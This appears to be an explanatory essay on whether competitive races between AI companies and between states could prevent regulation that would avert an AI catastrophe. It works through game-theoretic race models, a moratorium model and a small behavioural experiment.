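# Could coordination failures stop regulation that would prevent an AI catastrophe?

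## What would count as a coordination failure

Many researchers, and the heads of several leading companies, believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many of them also believe that rules on how companies build and release AI could lower the risk. Even if such rules would work, companies and governments may not adopt them. A company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that restrains its own industry may give an advantage to a rival state. So everyone involved could prefer to have the rules and still end up without them.

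In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival firms, soon voiced support. The economists write that the obstacle is each firm's fear that its competitors would continue at full speed while it held back.

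A failure to regulate is a coordination failure only if three conditions hold. Some rule must be able to prevent the catastrophe or make it much less likely. Every party must be better off with the rule than without it, even after bearing its share of the burden. And the parties must still fail to adopt it because each acts alone. The second condition depends on who counts as a party. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war, which is a failure of cooperation among companies but mostly benefits their customers. Conversely, if the public bears nearly all of the risk and the companies very little, the companies are benefiting at the public's expense rather than failing to coordinate.

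The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a collective action problem as one in which all the members of a group would be better off if everyone did a certain thing than if no one did, but they may still end up with a worse result because their interests, as they see them, conflict. The entry reserves "coordination problem" for cases where the only obstacle is a lack of information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. Either kind of problem can lead to a coordination failure. Free-riding means benefiting from the safety others provide without contributing to it. The incentive to free-ride may be the whole reason nobody has provided any safety, even though there is not yet any to benefit from.

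### Two other reasons for inaction

Sometimes a rule fails because it would leave somebody worse off. If a rule forbids the product that is a company's whole business, the others must compensate the company or have the power to overrule it, because reassurance about its rivals won't help. This is a conflict of interest, which better communication will not remove. There is also a mixed case, in which all parties prefer having a rule to having none, but their interests clash over which rule to choose. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, classes this combination as a collective action problem.

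In other cases the parties disagree about the facts. A government that thinks the danger is remote will reject a burdensome rule even if it trusts every other government completely, though evidence might change its mind. Views on the danger from AI differ widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on the largest scale. The rest, roughly half or more, put the chance below 10%. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), legal scholars who want states to regulate, accept in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

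All of these look the same from the outside, because in each case nothing happens. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed, and no pause followed. That alone does not show a coordination failure. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* offers two explanations for why no major jurisdiction has banned general AI. One is that the threat does not seem immediate. The other is that governments fear a ban would merely push the research elsewhere, and only this second explanation describes a coordination problem.

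The categories also overlap. Parties can defect from an arrangement that would have suited them because they misjudge their own interests or think their interests differ more than they do. Askell and colleagues note that correcting the mistake can then be enough to solve the problem.

### Which catastrophes and which rules

Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns three kinds. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. The second is large-scale misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure. The third is a gradual loss of human influence, with no single moment of disaster. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes one version in which many businesses each deploy somewhat capable systems with the wrong goals and humanity permanently loses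 power.

"Regulation" can mean mild duties, such as testing a system for dangerous capabilities before release, letting outside auditors inspect it and reporting accidents. It can also mean stricter rules that require a licence or forbid particular uses. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Mengesha (2026) adds shared protocols and standing bodies for responding once prevention has failed, which the companies' own policies neglect. He argues that institutions invest too little in these measures because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on a few.

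A moratorium, a binding halt to a defined kind of development, is at the strict end of the range. It may last for a fixed time, like the six months that the 2023 letter asked for, or until a condition is met. In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. A lasting ban, like the bans on human cloning, would go further. A party may well have good reason to accept safety tests but refuse a moratorium, so whether parties will regulate depends on the measure proposed.

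### Where and when coordination can fail

Coordination can fail between companies, within a country's politics or between states. It can fail between companies because safety work takes time and money that a competitor can spend on moving faster. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't keep cutting safety to compete because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety. A national law can do the same for AI companies, since it binds all of them at once and none has to trust the others.

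But somebody has to pass the law and keep it in force. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that safety needs commitment over years or decades, while politicians plan over much shorter periods. Its example is the 2023 US executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. The next administration revoked the order. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk from AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

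AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so a strict national law may just shift the competition to states, where no higher authority can bind everyone. The policy institute Chatham House considers binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI governance "close to impossible" under present conditions. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, finds the difficulty less obvious. She notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said AI poses a huge risk, and asks what exactly would stop four such powerful people from arranging a mutual pause and bringing China's leader into it. Her short blog post doesn't work out the details, but it is fair to ask what the specific obstacle is.

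At any of these levels, coordination can fail at several stages. The parties may never agree. They may agree but enact the rule only after someone has built the system it was meant to govern. Or they may enact it and not comply. For example, a country could sign an agreement and continue the work through a classified programme or a private company. Compliance matters more here than in many other fields. If nine in ten countries cut their pollution, the air gets cleaner. But some researchers argue that a single organisation deploying a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals could be enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, a rule that nearly everyone follows might do very little to prevent one.

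### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two countries, A and B, each face a 10% risk of losing 100, an expected loss of 10.

If both countries adopt a rule, the risk falls to 2% and the expected loss to 2. Each country saves 8 and pays 3 for the rule, for a net gain of 5.

If A adopts the rule alone, the risk to both countries falls only to 7%. A gains 3 from the lower risk but loses 3 by complying with the rule. It also loses an advantage worth g to B, perhaps in trade or military strength, so it ends up at −g. B gains 3 by free-riding on A's safety without adopting the rule, and g by competing against a rival that has restricted itself, so it ends up at 3 + g.

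Everything now depends on the size of g. With g = 4 the payoffs are these, A's first in each cell:

| | B regulates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 5, 5 | −4, 7 |
| **A does not** | 7, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B regulates, A gets 5 by regulating too and 7 by holding out. If B does not regulate, A gets −4 by regulating and 0 by holding out. A therefore holds out either way. B reasons in the same way, so both get 0 when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone (7 here), R for mutual restraint (5), P for mutual defection (0) and S for restraint alone (−4).

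With g = 1 the table changes:

| | B regulates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 5, 5 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B regulates, A now does best by regulating too, which gives it 5 rather than 4. If B does not regulate, A still does best by holding out, which gives it 0 rather than −1. This is a trust game, more often called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but defects if it expects the other to defect. ("Trust game" can also refer to a different game in which the players take turns.) Both tables have a bad outcome in which neither country regulates, but the good outcome is stable, once reached, only in the trust game. The threshold between the two games is g = 2, where holding out against a country that regulates gives 3 + 2 = 5, the same as mutual restraint.

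How much trust does the trust game need? Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will regulate. Askell and colleagues take cooperation to be rational when its expected value is higher than that of defection, which here means

5p − g(1 − p) > (3 + g)p

and this simplifies to p > g/2. With g = 1, A must think it more likely than not that B will regulate. With g = 0.2 a 10% chance is enough, and with g = 1.8 A needs to be more than 90% sure. So a trust game close to the switching point may be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. Above g = 2 no amount of trust will do, and somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 for breaking a joint rule would do it in the first table, provided that the other side could detect the breach and make the penalty stick. Any remedy that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, Askell and colleagues observe, but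 not the other way round. They add that single-round games like these probably make the prospects look too bleak, because parties who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

Changing the numbers in this example gives two cases that are not coordination failures. If the joint rule cost A 12 instead of 3, perhaps because A leads the industry and has more to give up, A would lose 4 from the rule while B still gained 5. This is a conflict of interest, which B could resolve by paying A an amount between 4 and 5, leaving both better off. In the second case, the rule costs B 3 as before, but B believes that the original risk is 2% and that the rule would remove four-fifths of it. B expects to save only 1.6, so it declines. A country that reasons this way would find the rule worth having only if the original risk were above 3.75%, so A and B disagree about evidence.

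Three views of the real situation disagree about these quantities. The first is that competition will defeat regulation, because the advantage to whoever holds out is too large and no one can enforce restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, defends a strong form of this view. The second is that self-interest will bring restraint, because a catastrophe would ruin the winner of the race along with the loser. (In the example, if each country's possible loss were 200 instead of 100, g = 4 would now give a trust game, with 13 for mutual restraint and 10 for defecting alone.) Roussel and colleagues argue that states could come to see a moratorium this way, and Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which profit-seeking firms would slow down on their own. The third view rejects the premise that everyone would gain. It holds that strong regulation would do more harm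 than good by shielding established firms from competitors, holding back useful technology or giving the lead to a less careful rival.

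## The view that competition will defeat regulation

Two groups hold this view, and they use it for opposite purposes. Some researchers want strong rules and fear that rivalry will prevent them. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write that "individually rational decisions can be collectively catastrophic," and give the Cold War as an example. Neither superpower wanted to live with the danger of nuclear war, but each saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival, so both kept building weapons.

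Other people cite the same rivalry as a reason to build AI faster. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that disputes their argument, quotes two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. One quoted passage reads, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." According to the passage, AI is not comparable to nuclear weapons, because a state that falls behind in nuclear arms can still threaten to retaliate, but a state that loses the AI race would have no time to respond by building its own system.

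The argument is strongest when a state or company thinks its rival will go ahead regardless. Holding back would then give up the prize without reducing the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this mathematically. If a catastrophe would harm every player equally, and is just as likely whether or not a given player joins the race, then that player faces the same expected harm either way, and only the prize affects its choice. The paper describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which companies invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it on average. This reasoning assumes that one player's restraint doesn't lower the risk, so it doesn't apply to a company whose own project is a large part of the danger.

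### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of how a race erodes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, and equals 1 − s.

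A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a much better one by skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because it gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does. So the trimming brings in εse/µ. It also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals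 the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or total safety if µ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

The formula shows why extra teams increase the danger. A team gains as much from trimming safety precautions however many rivals it has, but in a crowded race it is unlikely to win, so it will rarely suffer from its own recklessness. Enmity between teams increases the danger more directly, by making it worse to lose.

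The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take large risks and strong ones take smaller risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. This is not worth doing if s − Δ is less than s(1 − e), the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. The highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead is therefore Δ/e. If e = 1 and Δ = 0.1, that level is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

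Putting µ = 1 into the model's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but in the two rows with lower enmity, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

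The finding about knowledge is probably the least secure. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work in which a team that overestimates its rival puts too much effort into speed, so accurate information would make the race safer. It also cites work in which a team gives up when it learns it is far behind, which also lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes both effects because its teams can't misjudge each other or drop out.

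Armstrong and colleagues also leave out any authority that could impose a minimum level of safety, and any agreement between the teams. So the model describes what regulation would have to overcome, but doesn't show that regulation must fail. Even without regulation, two teams with e = 0.5 and no knowledge of anyone's capability choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing to move away from the dangerous outcome. The worst figures in the table come from e = 1, which means that a team considers a competitor's safe and working AI as bad as a disaster. A company probably wouldn't believe that, though a government might come closer to believing it about a hostile state.

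### A race between two states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries instead of teams. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later.

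If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. And if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger, which includes misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

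The left side is the increase in a country's chance of winning, multiplied by how much more winning is worth than coming second. If this product exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a trust game, which the paper calls a coordination game.

With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. One country's payoffs are then as follows:

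| | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 24 |

A country can gain by breaking mutual restraint at c = 10 but not at c = 20. In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates loses 16 by holding back, however large c is. The catastrophe term c cancels out, as it does in the suicide region, because Abraham and colleagues assign the same c whether one country accelerates or both do. They list this among the assumptions that later work could change, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If a second country's acceleration added further danger worth more than 16, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

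The model does not specify which game the United States and China are in, because that depends on what they believe about c. Abraham and colleagues say that if both countries think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are locked in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that took human extinction seriously would probably set c very high. Since x can't fall below zero, no prisoner's dilemma is possible once c is more than half of A − B. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject it. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, restraint also depends on how states see the danger. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

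Beliefs about timing matter too. In a second version of the model the countries go through many rounds, and each round passes without AGI with probability p. While they wait they earn interim returns: C each if both keep to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace in advance, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

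In the example with c = 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 0.67, so a small interim advantage from careful development is enough to sustain the arrangement. If the chance is 50%, the left side rises to 6, so a country that thinks AGI is close has less reason to wait.

But this works only if C is larger than F, which may well not be true. A country that accelerates while its rival is careful could sell better products and field better weapons long before AGI arrives. In that case, restraint is harder to sustain if AGI is distant, because the returns before it arrives matter more and favour the faster country.

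Cooperation is easier to sustain if countries can respond to what the other has done. Abraham and colleagues consider a rule under which both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. When AGI is far enough away, the rule can sustain caution under a much weaker condition, which is that C is larger than D, meaning that both do better in the meantime from shared caution than from a shared race. However, each country must be able to see that the other has accelerated, and enough rounds must remain for the threat of punishment to deter acceleration. Short timelines and poor monitoring therefore both support the view that competition will win.

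### Why a careful company may lose out

Companies face this difficulty before any catastrophe is in sight. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote in 2019, argue that firms in other industries invest in safety because of customers, courts and regulators, and that all three incentives are probably weaker for AI.

Customers reward safety only if they can recognise it, and hardly anyone can inspect a complex machine-learning model and estimate how likely it is to fail. Buyers can learn which products are unsafe from the harm they cause, but only after it has happened. Some of the people harmed will also never have bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as the owners. Companies tend to spend too little on protecting bystanders, because bystanders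 don't pay them.

The courts could make the company pay for such harm afterwards, but when Askell and colleagues wrote, it was uncertain who was liable if an autonomous system hurt a member of the public. A court also can't take more than a company owns, and after the worst catastrophes there might be nobody left to sue. Regulators can act earlier and set a minimum standard for everyone, but the threat of regulation only influences a company that expects somebody to carry it out.

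Competition makes all of this worse when being first is valuable. The first company can attract users who then find it hard to switch, and it can secure scarce talent, data and hardware. But Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find latecomers often do better. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't find this plausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

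They name five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust between developers
- large shared gains if everyone cooperates
- little to lose by cooperating when others don't
- little to gain by exploiting others' cooperation
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

In the earlier example of countries A and B, the third and fourth factors both mean that g, the advantage to whoever holds out, is small. The smaller g is, the less trust the countries need. Some of these factors can be changed. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies could correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborate on research, open more of their work to oversight, and create rewards for meeting safety standards.

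*Racing to Ruin* (2026) suggests that oversight may matter most. It models companies whose progress creates a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. This is a trust game, and the companies could in principle all stop. But if they can't reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that another will give up first.

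Anthropic made a promise alone when it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception shows that the company's reasoning matches the third factor on the list. A company loses little by pausing when it has a long lead, but may otherwise lose its place.

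The competition view predicts this change of policy, because the pledge bound only one company. The change is weaker evidence about regulation, which would bind the company's rivals too. A company that won't pause alone might still accept a rule that applied to everyone, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued for a wider slowdown. Competition is also a convenient reason to give, and a company that simply wanted the revenue would have changed its policy in the same way.

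### One race inside another

Those who think competition will defeat regulation argue that companies compete within a country while the country competes with others. In their view, a government could end the race between its companies with a national law binding all of them, but it hesitates to slow them down because it is in a race with other countries.

American politics offers some support for this view. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), which judges binding coordination on many aspects of AI governance to be close to impossible, notes that opponents of a slowdown or moratorium often cite competition with China. It adds that the US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to shield the industry from hard regulation, and that President Donald Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

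Their diagnosis covers other countries as well as the two leaders, the United States and China. The United States can itself regulate the many leading AI companies based there, so it sees no reason to accept limits by treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. The European Union has moved from safety towards competitiveness, under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash. Britain promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for the technology and care more about getting access to it than about writing strict rules. International bodies have little power to enforce rules against any of them.

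Some of these obstacles are not strictly coordination failures. If a developing country values access more than rules, or a government doubts that the danger is serious, removing the rivalry would not persuade it to support regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that the parties disagree about basic facts. They allow that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, and that a crisis could make governments agree to things they now refuse.

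The nested-races argument also counts against a domestic rule only to the extent that the rule slows the country down. In the RAND model, a duty to report accidents might leave x very close to a half, so that the country gives up almost nothing by adopting it. A moratorium would push x far lower. The argument is also weakest for whoever is well ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's position is known, a leader with a longer lead can take more safety precautions. Askell and colleagues say that in an endless race between companies, the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A government that says it is far ahead of China but has no time for safety tests should therefore explain to its citizens how both can be true.

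### An experiment with a small race

All of these models assume players who calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the task. Each played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds.

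The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units of money, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. A player who won or tied at the end could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

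If r is that maximum, two players who are always unsafe earn an average of 68(1 − r) each. Two who are always safe earn an average of 59 each, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Safety is therefore better for the pair only if r is above about 13%. At 10% there was no dilemma, because two unsafe players could expect slightly more than two safe ones, at 61 each. At 60% two unsafe players could expect 27 each, less than half of what safety would have given them, and at 90% about 7.

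From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices in the race.

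The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round, which more than doubled the odds in the simpler regressions. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain. The researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had found nothing. Of the four regressions that include a player's position in the race, only one shows players taking significantly more risks when behind (p = 0.048). That estimate applies to pairs in which both players had just played safe, and each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. In the two regressions that don't separate players by their previous choices, players took fewer risks when behind, though not significantly.

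Still, more than half of the choices were unsafe in races where both players would have done far better by being safe. This is partly due to the design, in which a player can beat an always-safe opponent by half a step. A single unsafe move in nine rounds therefore wins the whole prize, at a risk of under 7% when r is 60%. With a prize like that, two careful players have good reason to distrust each other. People disagree about whether AI has a prize like that.

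The experiment can show that people in a winner-takes-all race copy each other's recklessness, and that raising the penalty from severe to very severe may not stop them. It can't show how much of the recklessness was due to competition, because every participant had a competitor. The players' situation was also very different from that of two governments. The players were anonymous, could not make an agreement, and had about £2 at stake. Governments have advisers and months to deliberate, and they answer to people who would die if they got it wrong. In each round the players could also see their opponent's last choice and accumulated risk, which a government may be unable to find out about a rival.

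The largest difference is who bears the risk. In this race, only the winner risked a setback, and a setback hurt no one else, so a player who feared the danger could avoid it by letting the other player win. A country that lets its rival win the race to a dangerous AI would still be exposed to the danger. A government might therefore be more willing to race than these participants were if it thinks its own restraint would change nothing, or more willing to negotiate if it thinks an agreement would hold.

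## The view that self-interest will bring states to restraint

If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first gains nothing, because the disaster falls on that country as well as on its rival. Those who expect self-interest to bring restraint therefore think that even a government that cares only about its own survival should be reluctant to build such a system.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race. As in earlier arms races, a state that races could be overtaken or could frighten its rival into war. It could also win and then lose control of the AI it had built, which they consider a new kind of danger.

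People who think competition will defeat regulation can accept all of this. The two sides disagree about how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with losing the race, before a state would rather stop.

### A model of racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues built a model to answer that question. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The outcome depends on five quantities:

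- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and wealth. At Δ = 0 the states are equal.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the safe win of 1. Both states pay it, whichever of them built the system.
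- σ stands for technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.
- s is the level of safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

When W = 1, a state gets 0 if its rival wins safely, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than complete subordination. At C = 2, going from subordination to catastrophe is twice as large a loss as going from victory to subordination. A government that thought its rival's rule was as bad as extinction would have C = 0.

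If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard with probability 1 − P. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, which has the same effect as adding 0.15 to its capability. With equal states and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

If s is a state's own level of safety and r is its rival's, its expected utility is

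EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The first bracket is the value of winning. The second is the value of losing, which depends on the rival's precautions because only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. For one of two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives these payoffs:

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
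| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

At C = 1, a state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). So both race, even though each would prefer that both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.

In the world called Trust, where C = 5, a state does best by copying its rival, as in the trust game described earlier. In Safe Harmony, where C = 10, a state does slightly better by pausing even if its rival races, so both pause without needing any assurance.

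To find where one world gives way to another, Roussel and colleagues set the expected utilities of racing and pausing equal. Let q be the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice, and keep s at 0.85. The state pauses against a pausing rival when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and it pauses against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For equal states q is 0.5. The thresholds then come out as follows:

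| | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Between the two figures in each row, the states are in a trust game. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds because losing hurts less. More uncertainty lowers them because a state that races alone is less likely to win (68% of the time with σ = 0.2, rather than 82%).

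In the first row, the trust game covers a wide range of values, and how much a state must trust its rival varies greatly across that range. At C = 2, a state does better by pausing only if it thinks its rival is at least about 79% likely to pause, while at C = 5 a 20% chance is enough.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice, and 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. Once C is above 1.35, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it has a lot to lose from a catastrophe and a good chance of winning safely. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.56.

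When C is above 3.56, both states pause. Neither has to trust the other, because the state that is behind knows the leader would pause anyway. Two equal states pause without needing trust only when C is above 8.86. A moderate lead can therefore make restraint more secure, if the state that is behind is frightened enough.

### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues' preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the pause it describes is milder than the ban on superintelligence that some campaigners want. A state that pauses takes full precautions but stays in the contest. Against an equal rival that races, it still has an 18% chance of winning, which is the only reason pausing alone can ever be in a state's interest.

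Suppose instead that a state under a moratorium builds nothing, so that a lone racer always wins. With W = 1, a state that held back alone would get −0.15C, and one that joined the race would get 0.425 − 0.15C. The catastrophe term cancels out, as it did in the RAND model of two countries, so joining the race is better however large C is.

Safe Harmony therefore disappears, but the trust game remains. If each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, neither would break a mutual ban when C is above about 2.3. Self-interest could keep both states in a real moratorium, but it would not make either stop alone.

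The model also assigns no risk to a pause. If a pausing winner still ran a 5% risk of catastrophe and nothing else changed, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.59 to about 2.7. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk from racing on surveys of researchers, but they acknowledge that median forecasts of outright extinction are often around 5%. A state that thought racing carried only a 5% risk, and expected the same boost from it, would break a mutual pause at any C below about 6.8.

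Their account of uncertainty is also questionable. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one state always wins, so σ measures how far luck can outweigh capability. Adding a chance that nobody succeeds to the model might change the thresholds in other ways.

Both states in the model also have the same C. If one of two equal states has C = 1 and the other has C = 5, the first races regardless and the second, expecting this, races too, so one dismissive government is enough to start the race. Roussel and colleagues say that later work should include differing beliefs. They also mention domestic politics, since leaders who face an election soon may not act on their country's long-term interest. Another possibility they mention is that the loser carries on and builds its own system later, in which case a careful winner would not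 have removed the danger.

### Whether governments are becoming more afraid

The model gives no value for C, and a government acts on its own estimate. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. Much of their evidence dates from 2023, including the open letter asking for a six-month pause, a statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of researchers, several opinion polls, the American executive order on AI safety, and the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration of concern. They take this as a sign that fear of losing control had begun to drive policy. The executive order ended with the administration that issued it.

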